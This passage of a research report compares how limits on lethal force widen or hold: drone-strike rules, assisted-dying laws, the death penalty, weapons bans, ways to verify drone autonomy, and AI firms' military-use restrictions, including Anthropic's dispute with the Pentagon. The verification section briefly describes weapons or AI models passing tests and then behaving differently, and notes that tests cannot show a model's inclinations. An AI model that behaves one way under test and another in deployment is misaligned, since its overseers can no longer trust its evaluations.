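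Jamming and rivalry explain most of the change. Both armies would have wanted better guidance whatever they had allowed before, so the war is weak evidence that one permission causes the next, but better evidence that the next step becomes easier. A drone that can already follow a lorry on video has much of the equipment it would need to pick one out. In January 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, who was then Ukraine's digital minister and became defence minister three years later, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

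### Assisted dying in Canada, the Netherlands and Oregon

Assisted dying is the most closely measured lethal permission, because doctors must report every case to the authorities. Canada's 2016 law allowed it for adults with a "grievous and irremediable" condition whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". A Quebec court struck down the requirement of foreseeable death in 2019. The federal government didn't appeal, and in March 2021 Parliament extended the law to people who weren't near death, requiring that they be assessed for at least 90 days. It also abolished the ten-day waiting period for people who were near death. Parliament also planned to include people whose only condition was a mental illness, but has repeatedly postponed this, most recently in 2024, until March 2027.

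Health Canada counted about 7,600 assisted deaths in 2020 and 16,499 in 2024, which was 5.1% of all deaths. Most of the increase came from greater use by people who would have met the original medical test, although critics often attribute it to the 2021 law. That law made people who were not near death eligible, and they accounted for 732 of the deaths in 2024, or about 8% of the increase since 2020. Nearly all the rest would have met the original test. The law's true effect is probably larger than 8%, because ending the waiting period may have added some deaths and assessors have discretion over what "reasonably foreseeable" means.

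The Dutch euthanasia law of 2002 requires "unbearable" suffering with no prospect of improvement, and has never required the patient to be dying. Parliament has not changed this test, but doctors and review committees have applied it to more kinds of patient. Reported cases involving psychiatric suffering rose from two in 2010 to 219 in 2024. Part of that rise is greater use of an existing permission, since the Dutch Supreme Court had accepted in 1994 that psychiatric suffering could qualify. In 2020 the same court confirmed that doctors may act on an earlier written request from someone whose dementia has since become severe. A separate regulation in 2024 covered incurably ill children aged one to eleven, who can't legally request euthanasia.

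Total Dutch cases rose from 1,882 in 2002 to 9,958 in 2024. Psychiatric illness and dementia accounted for 646 of the 2024 cases, or 6.5%. The contested categories are therefore small in both countries, although a small share won't reassure someone who believes that doctors should never end the life of a psychiatric patient.

Oregon's assisted-dying law, in force since 1997, still covers only adults whom two doctors expect to die within six months, but other conditions have loosened. Since 2020, patients who are likely to die within the 15-day waiting period can skip it. The state stopped enforcing its residence requirement in 2022 to settle a lawsuit, and the legislature repealed it the next year. The interpretation of "six months" may also have loosened, since a state health official said in 2017 that patients could qualify even if treatment they had declined would have kept them alive.

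Deaths under Oregon's assisted-dying law rose more than twentyfold, from 16 in 1998 to 376 in 2024, while the main medical limit stayed the same. Growth in use does not prove a slippery slope, because by that measure Oregon would wrongly appear to have slipped further than the Netherlands.

Oregon's limit probably held while Canada's didn't because the two countries' top courts ruled differently. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the constitution protected access to assisted dying for some patients, so patients excluded by the 2016 law could sue for access. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 1997 that there was no such constitutional right, so patients with more than six months to live had to persuade legislators. Oregon's residence rule was open to a different constitutional challenge, and it ended soon after someone brought one. Using a number may also have helped Oregon's limit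 hold, because "six months", though somewhat arbitrary, is harder to interpret broadly than "unbearable".

### The US death penalty

The US Supreme Court allowed executions to resume in 1976 and has since narrowed who can be executed by states. It excluded people with intellectual disabilities in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) and those who were under 18 at the time of the crime in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005). In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) it ruled out death sentences for child rape and other crimes against individuals if the victim survived. It did not rule on crimes against the state, such as treason and espionage.

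The first two decisions reversed rulings from 1989, when the Court had allowed both kinds of execution. The justices judged whether a punishment still met society's "evolving standards of decency" partly by counting the states that prohibited it. Only two states with the death penalty had exempted people with intellectual disabilities in 1989, but 18 had done so by 2002. A court that reasons this way can turn voluntary restraint by many states into a rule for all of them. Permission to kill narrowed here instead of widening, which depended on prisoners being able to bring their cases to a court with the power to bind the states.

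Legislators have often tried to expand the death penalty. Congress extended the federal death penalty to about 60 offences in 1994. In 2023 Florida made the rape of a child a capital crime again, openly inviting the Court to reconsider *Kennedy*. That year it also let judges impose death if eight of twelve jurors recommended it, instead of all twelve. Several states have since passed similar laws on child rape. In January 2025 Trump told the attorney general to seek the overruling of precedents that limit capital punishment. The limits also depend on narrow majorities, since *Roper* and *Kennedy* were both decided five to four.

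Use of the death penalty has also varied independently of the rules governing it. Executions fell from 98 in 1999 to 11 in 2021, then rose to 47 in 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. None of the three exclusions changed during the increase since 2021.

### The cases compared

| Permission | Original terms | Main later changes | Change in use | Change in eligibility or autonomy | Likely cause |
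|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drone strikes | Those behind the 2001 attacks | Rules tightened in 2013 and 2022, loosened in 2017 and 2025; more groups | Somalia: 14 strikes in 2016, 10 in 2024, 124 in 2025 | Wider, with reversals | Presidents can change the rules alone |
| Autonomy in Ukraine | No published limit; pilots steered | Final guidance, then coordinated attacks; machine selection disputed | About 10,000 AI drones bought in 2024; 33,000 kits announced in 2025 | More autonomy | Jamming and rivalry |
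| Assisted dying, Canada | Death "reasonably foreseeable" (2016) | Requirement dropped in 2021 | About 7,600 deaths in 2020, 16,499 in 2024 | Wider | Court rulings on patients' rights |
| Assisted dying, Netherlands | "Unbearable" suffering (2002) | Broader application; separate rule for young children in 2024 | 1,882 cases in 2002, 9,958 in 2024 | Wider | A broad test that doctors interpret |
| Assisted dying, Oregon | Residents with six months to live (1997) | Shorter wait from 2020; residence rule repealed in 2023 | 16 deaths in 1998, 376 in 2024 | Medical limit unchanged; non-residents added | A fixed number, and no constitutional right to more |
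| US death penalty | State and federal laws upheld from 1976 | Exclusions in 2002, 2005 and 2008 | 98 executions in 1999, 11 in 2021, 47 in 2025 | Narrower | Prisoners could sue, and states had shown restraint |

Access to the courts seems to matter a great deal, but its effect depends on who can sue. In Canada, people excluded by the assisted dying rule sued and widened it, while in the United States, condemned prisoners sued and narrowed the death penalty. People abroad whom an American drone might kill can rarely sue, and American judges have generally declined to hear challenges to strikes, so the president sets the rules. The targets of autonomous weapons would probably be in the same position, unable to challenge a wider licence in advance, while the weapons' makers and users could request one every year.

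The wording also made some difference. "Imminent threat", "associated forces" and "unbearable suffering" all left officials or doctors room to include new people without an amendment, while the six-month requirement left them little. But precise wording would not have stopped a president from replacing the rules by signing new ones, and it would not protect Directive 3000.09 from that either.

Six cases are too few to establish a general rate. Four clearly widened, but even if the six were a random sample, the true share of permissions that widen could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The sample isn't random, since three of the cases concern assisted dying and all six are well known partly because people argued about how they changed. The result also depends on what counts as a case. More than ten US jurisdictions have adopted Oregon's six-month limit, and counting each separately would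 make stability look normal.

The invented comparison assumed a 10% chance of widening each year, which implies an average wait of ten years. That is within the range of these cases but doesn't fit them all. Canada dropped its main medical limit after less than five years. Oregon's limit has lasted so long that one with a 10% chance of failing each year would have only about a 5% chance of lasting as long.

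The comparison with war is weakest for assisted dying, because the person who dies has normally asked to. Many people regard Canada's 2021 change as an increase in freedom, which no one could say of being targeted by a drone. Executions also differ from war, since they follow years of public appeals and the prisoner can't fight back or change tactics, while armies act quickly and often secretly against enemies who adapt. The drone strikes are therefore the closest precedent for autonomous weapons and deserve more weight than the other cases, even though people chose the targets. But they are only one country's experience, and much of it depended on which president was in office.

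## How well weapons bans have held

Bans should be judged the same way as permissions, by what the rule said at first, who broke it and whether it lasted. The rules on chemical weapons, blinding lasers, submarine attacks on merchant ships and anti-personnel mines are useful to compare because their results differed so much, but four cases picked for contrast can't give a general success rate.

### Chemical weapons

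The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let states keep it, and many reserved the right to reply in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. In the Second World War the main armies in Europe held large stocks of gas but didn't use it against each other on the battlefield. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, and then against its own Kurdish citizens.

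The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Its 193 members had to declare any stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

Inspectors have more trouble with weapons that governments don't declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons but kept some back. International investigators later blamed the Syrian government for further attacks, including a sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack in Douma in 2018. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors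 couldn't search properly for what remained until the government fell in December 2024.

Russia finished destroying its declared stock of chemical weapons in 2017. The next year, according to the British government, Russian agents tried to kill a former spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent. The United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, and Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that such attacks had become widespread. Russia denies these accusations. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member is known to have done so.

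### Blinding lasers

The CCW's 1995 protocol forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't forbid making or owning them, and it has no inspectors. Lasers that measure distances or dazzle an enemy's sensors remain lawful, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. A Chinese company was already offering a portable blinding laser for sale in 1995. Just as the talks ended, the Pentagon cancelled an American laser weapon that could have damaged eyes.

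No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since they were banned. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) lists this ban among those that states regularly respect although nobody verifies compliance. But armies gave up little, because a soldier who can point a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person instead, and the lasers armies wanted for aiming bombs stayed legal. The case is a good precedent for acting before a weapon spreads, but much weaker evidence of whether armies would obey a ban on something they need.

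### Submarines and merchant ships

The rule on submarines limited how they could be used but didn't ban them. Under the London Protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats on the open sea generally didn't count as a place of safety. Britain, the United States, Japan and Germany all accepted the rule.

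On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed ship, and Berlin at first told its submarines to follow the protocol. But Britain was arming its merchant ships and had told them to report submarines by radio, so surfacing to give a warning became very dangerous. Germany dropped the restrictions in stages, and in August 1940 it declared that it would sink ships on sight around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and its submarines went on to sink more than 1,000 merchant ships.

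After the war, no great power was left to enforce the protocol. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated it, but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and American navies had also sunk ships on sight.

### Mines under two sets of rules

Anti-personnel mines allow a more direct comparison, because states regulated them in one treaty and banned them in another a year later. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2015 Yale Law Journal piece, notes that campaigners against autonomous weapons cited the mine ban as a precedent.

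| | CCW rules, 1996 | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Allowed in fenced and guarded minefields; elsewhere, mines must destroy or deactivate themselves | Never |
| Stocks | Allowed if detectors can find the mines | Destroy within four years, except some for training |
| Mined land | Clear after the fighting ends | Clear within ten years, with extensions |
| United States, Russia, China and India | All joined | None joined |
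| Leaving | One year's notice, but not during a war | Six months' notice, but not during a war |

The ban has done far more than the CCW rules to remove mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, reports that 94 members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, which the CCW rules did not require. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for doing so by many years. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) records 163 square kilometres cleared in 2025.

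Use has fallen less steadily. Around a dozen governments were laying these mines at the turn of the century. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found new use by five governments: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Armed groups also laid mines in at least a dozen countries, most of them treaty members, whose governments could not stop them.

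Recorded mine casualties fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013 and have risen since, to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. These counts include casualties from unexploded shells and homemade mines. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, about a quarter of the total and the most they had caused in any year since 2011. Half of the 2025 casualties occurred in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the mine ban.

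The improvement can't all be credited to the ban, since the states that joined early were often those that needed mines least. But the CCW rules have done no better when seriously tested. They bind Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022 and caused thousands of casualties, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Laying huge numbers of mines doesn't in itself violate the rules, provided that the army fences, records and guards them or makes them self-destruct.

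### The European withdrawals

In March 2025 Lithuania withdrew from the 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It was the first state to leave a treaty of this kind. Lithuania had declared that it owned no cluster munitions, so it left to keep the option of acquiring them.

The mine treaty lost five members soon afterwards. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had fundamentally changed their security. In UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), a speaker at the launch of Landmine Monitor explained that they were entitled to leave because they were not at war. Ukraine could not leave, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends. The treaty applies "under any circumstances" and has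 no procedure for suspension, and several members formally objected to the suspension.

Only five states have left the treaty, which still has 162 members. With an average of about 150 members over 27 years, that is roughly one exit for every 800 years of membership, or about 0.12% a year, far below the 10% a year in the invented example of a permission that widens. But that average is almost useless for predicting what a state will do when it faces a threat. Of the eight European states bordering Russia that had joined the treaty, five have left and Ukraine has suspended its obligations. Only Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally, have done neither.

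Poland and Finland, which have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, plan to make millions of them, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026) reports that Finland alone is preparing to build a million. Finland had destroyed about as many by 2015 to comply with the treaty.

Finland expects to take about two and a half years to reverse its ban. It gave notice of withdrawal in July 2025 and expects full capability by the end of 2027. Its example supports the argument that a state can change its mind after banning a weapon, but a state under sudden attack might not have that much time.

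The treaty still restricts the states that stayed in it. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) reports a warning from FOI, Sweden's defence research agency, that the Swedish reading of the ban prevents Swedish troops from planning or operating alongside Finnish mines. Sweden is supposed to help defend Finland, so it may face pressure to reinterpret the ban or leave it. A Reuters report by Le Poidevin (2026), *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, lists the exits from the treaty, along with geopolitical tensions, as part of the difficult setting for the GGE's talks on autonomous weapons.

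### Why some limits held

The Second World War comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same governments kept the ban on gas and broke the protocol that required submarines to warn merchant ships before sinking them. Gas was of modest use against soldiers with masks, and it slowed the attacker too. Submarines could have starved Britain, but only by attacking without warning, so following the protocol would have meant giving up most of the advantage that made them worth building.

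The threat of retaliation also worked differently for gas than for attacks on merchant ships. Germany and Britain both had gas, and both had cities that could be attacked with it. But the British blockade had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans, so Germany had little to fear from retaliation against its own trade. The threat of retaliation protects a limit only if both sides would suffer from the limit's collapse. Ethiopians, Iraqi Kurds and Syrian rebels were attacked with gas and could not retaliate in kind.

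| Limit | Military value of breaking it | Are violations easy to see? | Could the victim reply in kind? | Stigma | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, main armies in Europe, 1939–45 | Modest | Yes | Yes | Strong | Held |
| Gas against weaker enemies | Modest | Yes, though governments deny them | Rarely | Strong | Broken repeatedly |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Fairly | Yes | Strong | Held |
| Submarine attacks without warning | Very high | Yes | Not equally | Weak once war began | Collapsed |
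| Anti-personnel mines | Modest, but higher beside Russia | Yes | Usually | Strong until recently | Held by most members |

These ratings are rough judgements, but military value seems to matter most. Visibility helps, since nobody can punish a violation they don't notice, yet every torpedoed ship was a visible violation and the rule still collapsed. Stigma is harder to weigh. The Syrian government always denied using gas, so it presumably expected admitting it to have consequences, but that didn't stop the attacks. Researchers writing for Uppsala University (2026) argue that the cluster munitions ban damaged users' reputations, and recommend the same kind of treaty for autonomous weapons. The risk of such damage evidently didn't deter the United States, which never joined the ban and sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

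Few armies depend yet on autonomous weapons that target people, so a ban on them would share the main advantage of the blinding-laser protocol. But these weapons probably have much more military value than blinding lasers, since they would keep working when jamming cuts off a remote pilot. Violations would also be harder to detect than in any of the older cases.

### Why inspecting a drone settles little

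Arms inspectors have mostly counted large objects. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how the START treaties let American and Russian inspectors watch certain sites around the clock and inspect any vehicle or container big enough to hold a treaty-limited weapon. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain that inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI.

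A drone's autonomy depends on its software, which few armies would let foreigners read and any army could change after an inspection. The German physicist Altmann therefore thinks a ban on all armed drones would be the easiest to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and the fittings that hold weapons (*Verification Is Possible*, 2024). This ban would be broader than the one CNAS suggested. However, Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban because around 40 countries already own armed drones.

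Governments have sometimes banned only what they could check. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. A similar compromise on autonomous weapons might leave out drones.

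### Sealed records of human commands

Gubrud and Altmann's answer is to check attacks afterwards instead of weapons beforehand. Every attack by an uncrewed weapon would need a human command, and the army would have to be able to prove that someone gave it. The method has several steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
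2. Software computes a hash of this record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and nobody can work backwards from it to the contents.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is open to inspection, stores the hash with the time of the command.
4. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fires.
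5. A treaty organisation collects the hashes during periodic inspections, while the army keeps the footage.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the footage of particular attacks and computes the hash again. If the codes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack.

The command must come before the shot, and the second box shows that the weapon was in contact with the station. An enemy who stole the hashes would learn nothing useful. Armies already record most remote attacks, so the extra equipment would be cheap.

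Organisers could randomly pick attacks to check. If one attack in 1,000 were illegal, a check of 1,000 records would have a 63% chance of including at least one illegal attack, and a check of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. But this works only if the army logs its illegal attacks. An army that wanted to cheat would send out drones with no glass box to record their attacks. Inspectors would then need another reason to suspect those attacks, such as wreckage or a witness.

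Matching hashes also prove only that the record hasn't changed since someone sealed it. An army could stage the footage before sealing it, although doing so for thousands of attacks would take many people and risk a leak. Drones that explode on impact destroy the second box. Altmann proposes that they send their data back before the strike, but jamming might prevent this. Altmann admits that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and says the scheme mainly lacks political will.

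The records could be quite good at exposing approvals given in name only, since they would show whether an operator looked at the screen for two minutes or two seconds. Gubrud and Altmann would also require commanders to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. The approvals that officers described for Lavender would fail that test, and so would much of the AI-assisted targeting that armies now consider normal, which makes it hard to win support for the requirement.

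### Clues from wreckage, speed and code

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) suggests several checks that don't need the other side's cooperation. Investigators can collect crashed drones, which the war in Ukraine has produced in vast numbers, and read their flight logs and video. A drone that can't receive commands probably operated without human control. Observers can also look for reactions faster than any human's, or for swarms too large for the available operators to control.

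Each clue that a drone is autonomous can mislead. Many drones in Ukraine receive their commands through a fibre-optic cable, so a missing radio doesn't prove autonomy. A drone that guides itself in its last seconds also reacts at machine speed, though a person chose the target. Kallenborn notes that a mass of drones may be following programmed routes, and that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

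Kallenborn also considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. That may be true of drones that recognise people or vehicles on video, but a drone that targets radars can work without such a chip because it compares signals with a stored list. Israel's Harpy did much the same in the 1990s with the electronics of the time.

*AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes inspecting a weapon's hardware and then making sure that nothing changes. Inspectors would find out which parts of the weapon an AI chip controls and take a hash of the approved code. Monitors attached to the weapon could then detect unexpected activity from the faint radiation its electronics emit. This would make secret changes harder, but someone must first establish that the approved code is harmless, and every legitimate update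 would need another inspection. Drone makers in Ukraine sometimes change their software within weeks to get round new jamming. Attaching a monitor to each of a million disposable drones also seems unrealistic.

Testing a drone's behaviour from outside has a different weakness, because the drone could pass every trial on a test range and then switch to another mode at a particular time or place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers agreements under which countries promise that their AI models won't, for instance, carry out a military first strike. It concludes that current tests can't establish how a model is inclined to behave, and would be unlikely to work against a government that wanted to deceive the testers.

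Used together, these methods could probably detect a large army that relied on banned weapons for months, because the army would have to test the weapons and train thousands of soldiers, and it would lose many drones to the enemy. The methods would be poor at detecting a small secret stock, or an autonomous mode that an army kept in reserve for a crisis.

### Regulated permission has the same problem

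The conditions in a regulated permission are just as hard to check from outside as compliance with a ban, which opponents often say nobody could verify. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds that the American version of human control consists largely of software checks, realistic tests, training and procedures. The radar drone's time limit, for example, is a setting, and an inspector who took the drone apart would not learn whether its unit sets it to 30 minutes or 30 hours.

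The Pentagon's reviewers have an advantage over treaty inspectors because they can read the code and order more tests. Other governments and many customers can't. The Future Society, a policy group that studied weapons sales to Africa, reports that buyers often can't independently verify the software that shapes targeting. A government that bought a drone with such software would have to rely partly on the manufacturer's word in its legal review.

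One remedy, proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), is to tie the review to a particular version of the software. A military would register each autonomous system along with the state of its AI model. If the system later learned something without authorisation, the next check would detect the change, and the system could lose some or all of its permission. These checks would help catch the gradual changes that reviewers tend to miss. They would not detect a change made and reversed between checks, or show that a commander had kept the approved software but sent the drone somewhere its reviewers had never considered.

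Compliance is in one respect harder to verify under regulated permission than under a ban. Suppose investigators recover a drone that has software for picking out people and no means of receiving commands. The drone would be strong evidence that a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons had been violated. To show a violation of regulated permission, investigators would also need the drone's test results, its settings on the day it was used and the orders its commander received, all of which are held by the army under investigation.

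## Limits set by AI companies on military use

Companies that supply AI models to armed forces can also refuse certain uses outright or allow them on conditions. Unlike a treaty, a company's published rules bind only that company, which can usually change them on its own. A government customer may also be powerful enough to punish the company for following them.

### Google and OpenAI drop their bans

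Google made the best-known refusal to develop AI for weapons in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Its new AI principles ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The word "principal" left room for argument about whether the principles ruled out software with many uses.

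On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole list of applications it would not pursue, less than seven years after adopting it. In its revised principles, Google replaced this ban with conditions, promising "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

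OpenAI's usage policies banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until January 2024. The company then removed the second ban but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. It explained that some national security work, such as securing software against hackers, fitted its mission. The dropped ban was easier to check, because outsiders can often find out whether a customer is an army but rarely what the army does with the software. By June 2025 OpenAI had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

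*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and four AI companies: OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The Intercept, which published the article, had to sue for the records.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, accepted military customers but prohibited certain uses. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes terms that by January 2026 allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

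These exclusions are narrow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. Under that definition, the exclusion would bar Claude from running the radar-hunting drone but not from ranking targets in a decision-support system like Lavender, even if officers spent only 20 seconds approving each name. The surveillance exclusion protects only Americans.

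Anthropic did not intend the weapons exclusion to be permanent. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not currently carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He added that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable. The exclusion resembled the moratorium Heyns proposed, except that a company would decide when it ended. Anthropic published no error rate or test for deciding when to end it.

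The surveillance exclusion is closer to a permanent ban, because a more accurate model would make surveillance more of a problem. Amodei argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, the government can buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Anthropic's stated case against autonomous weapons, by contrast, rested mainly on reliability, although it also told the court that dropping its essential limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which suggests that reliability was not its only concern.

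### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon began pressing the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

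Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services needed for national defence. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

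Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

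Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

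### Two courts, two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two laws that different courts review. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

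| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

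The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but they disagreed with Lin about why the government acted. Lin relied on posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and on a memo in which Michael complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority in Washington accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the government excluded the company because it refused the contract term.

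Both explanations could be partly true. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its Pentagon work, which supports the majority's view. But it had also kept the same two exclusions for years, and officials gave it a top-secret clearance during that time. The order to cut off all trade between Anthropic and military contractors is especially hard to explain as a reaction to a contract term, since it covered business unrelated to the military.

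On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it. Lin's ruling still stops the government from enforcing the wider boycott, and other agencies may use Claude. The National Security Agency had already begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

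### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that limits on military use should come from the elected president and the laws Congress writes, because a company answers to neither voters nor soldiers if its restrictions cause a mission to fail. Michael objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". A Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". On this view the exclusions were unnecessary, but the department still objected to a supplier having the power to impose them.

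That assurance may not rule out weapons that choose their own targets, because a person who launches one is arguably "involved". Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons, so Anthropic's exclusion would have barred some that the Pentagon could lawfully build.

Michael also complained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the exclusions. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but it would have required a company executive to approve urgent military requests. A fixed exclusion would have avoided this, because commanders would have known in advance that they needed other software. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that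 arises when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

Amodei agreed that the military and "not private companies" should make military decisions. But he claimed that a supplier knows its own model's faults and may decline to sell it for work it does badly. An engine maker that refused to certify a car engine for a helicopter would not be making a military decision. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

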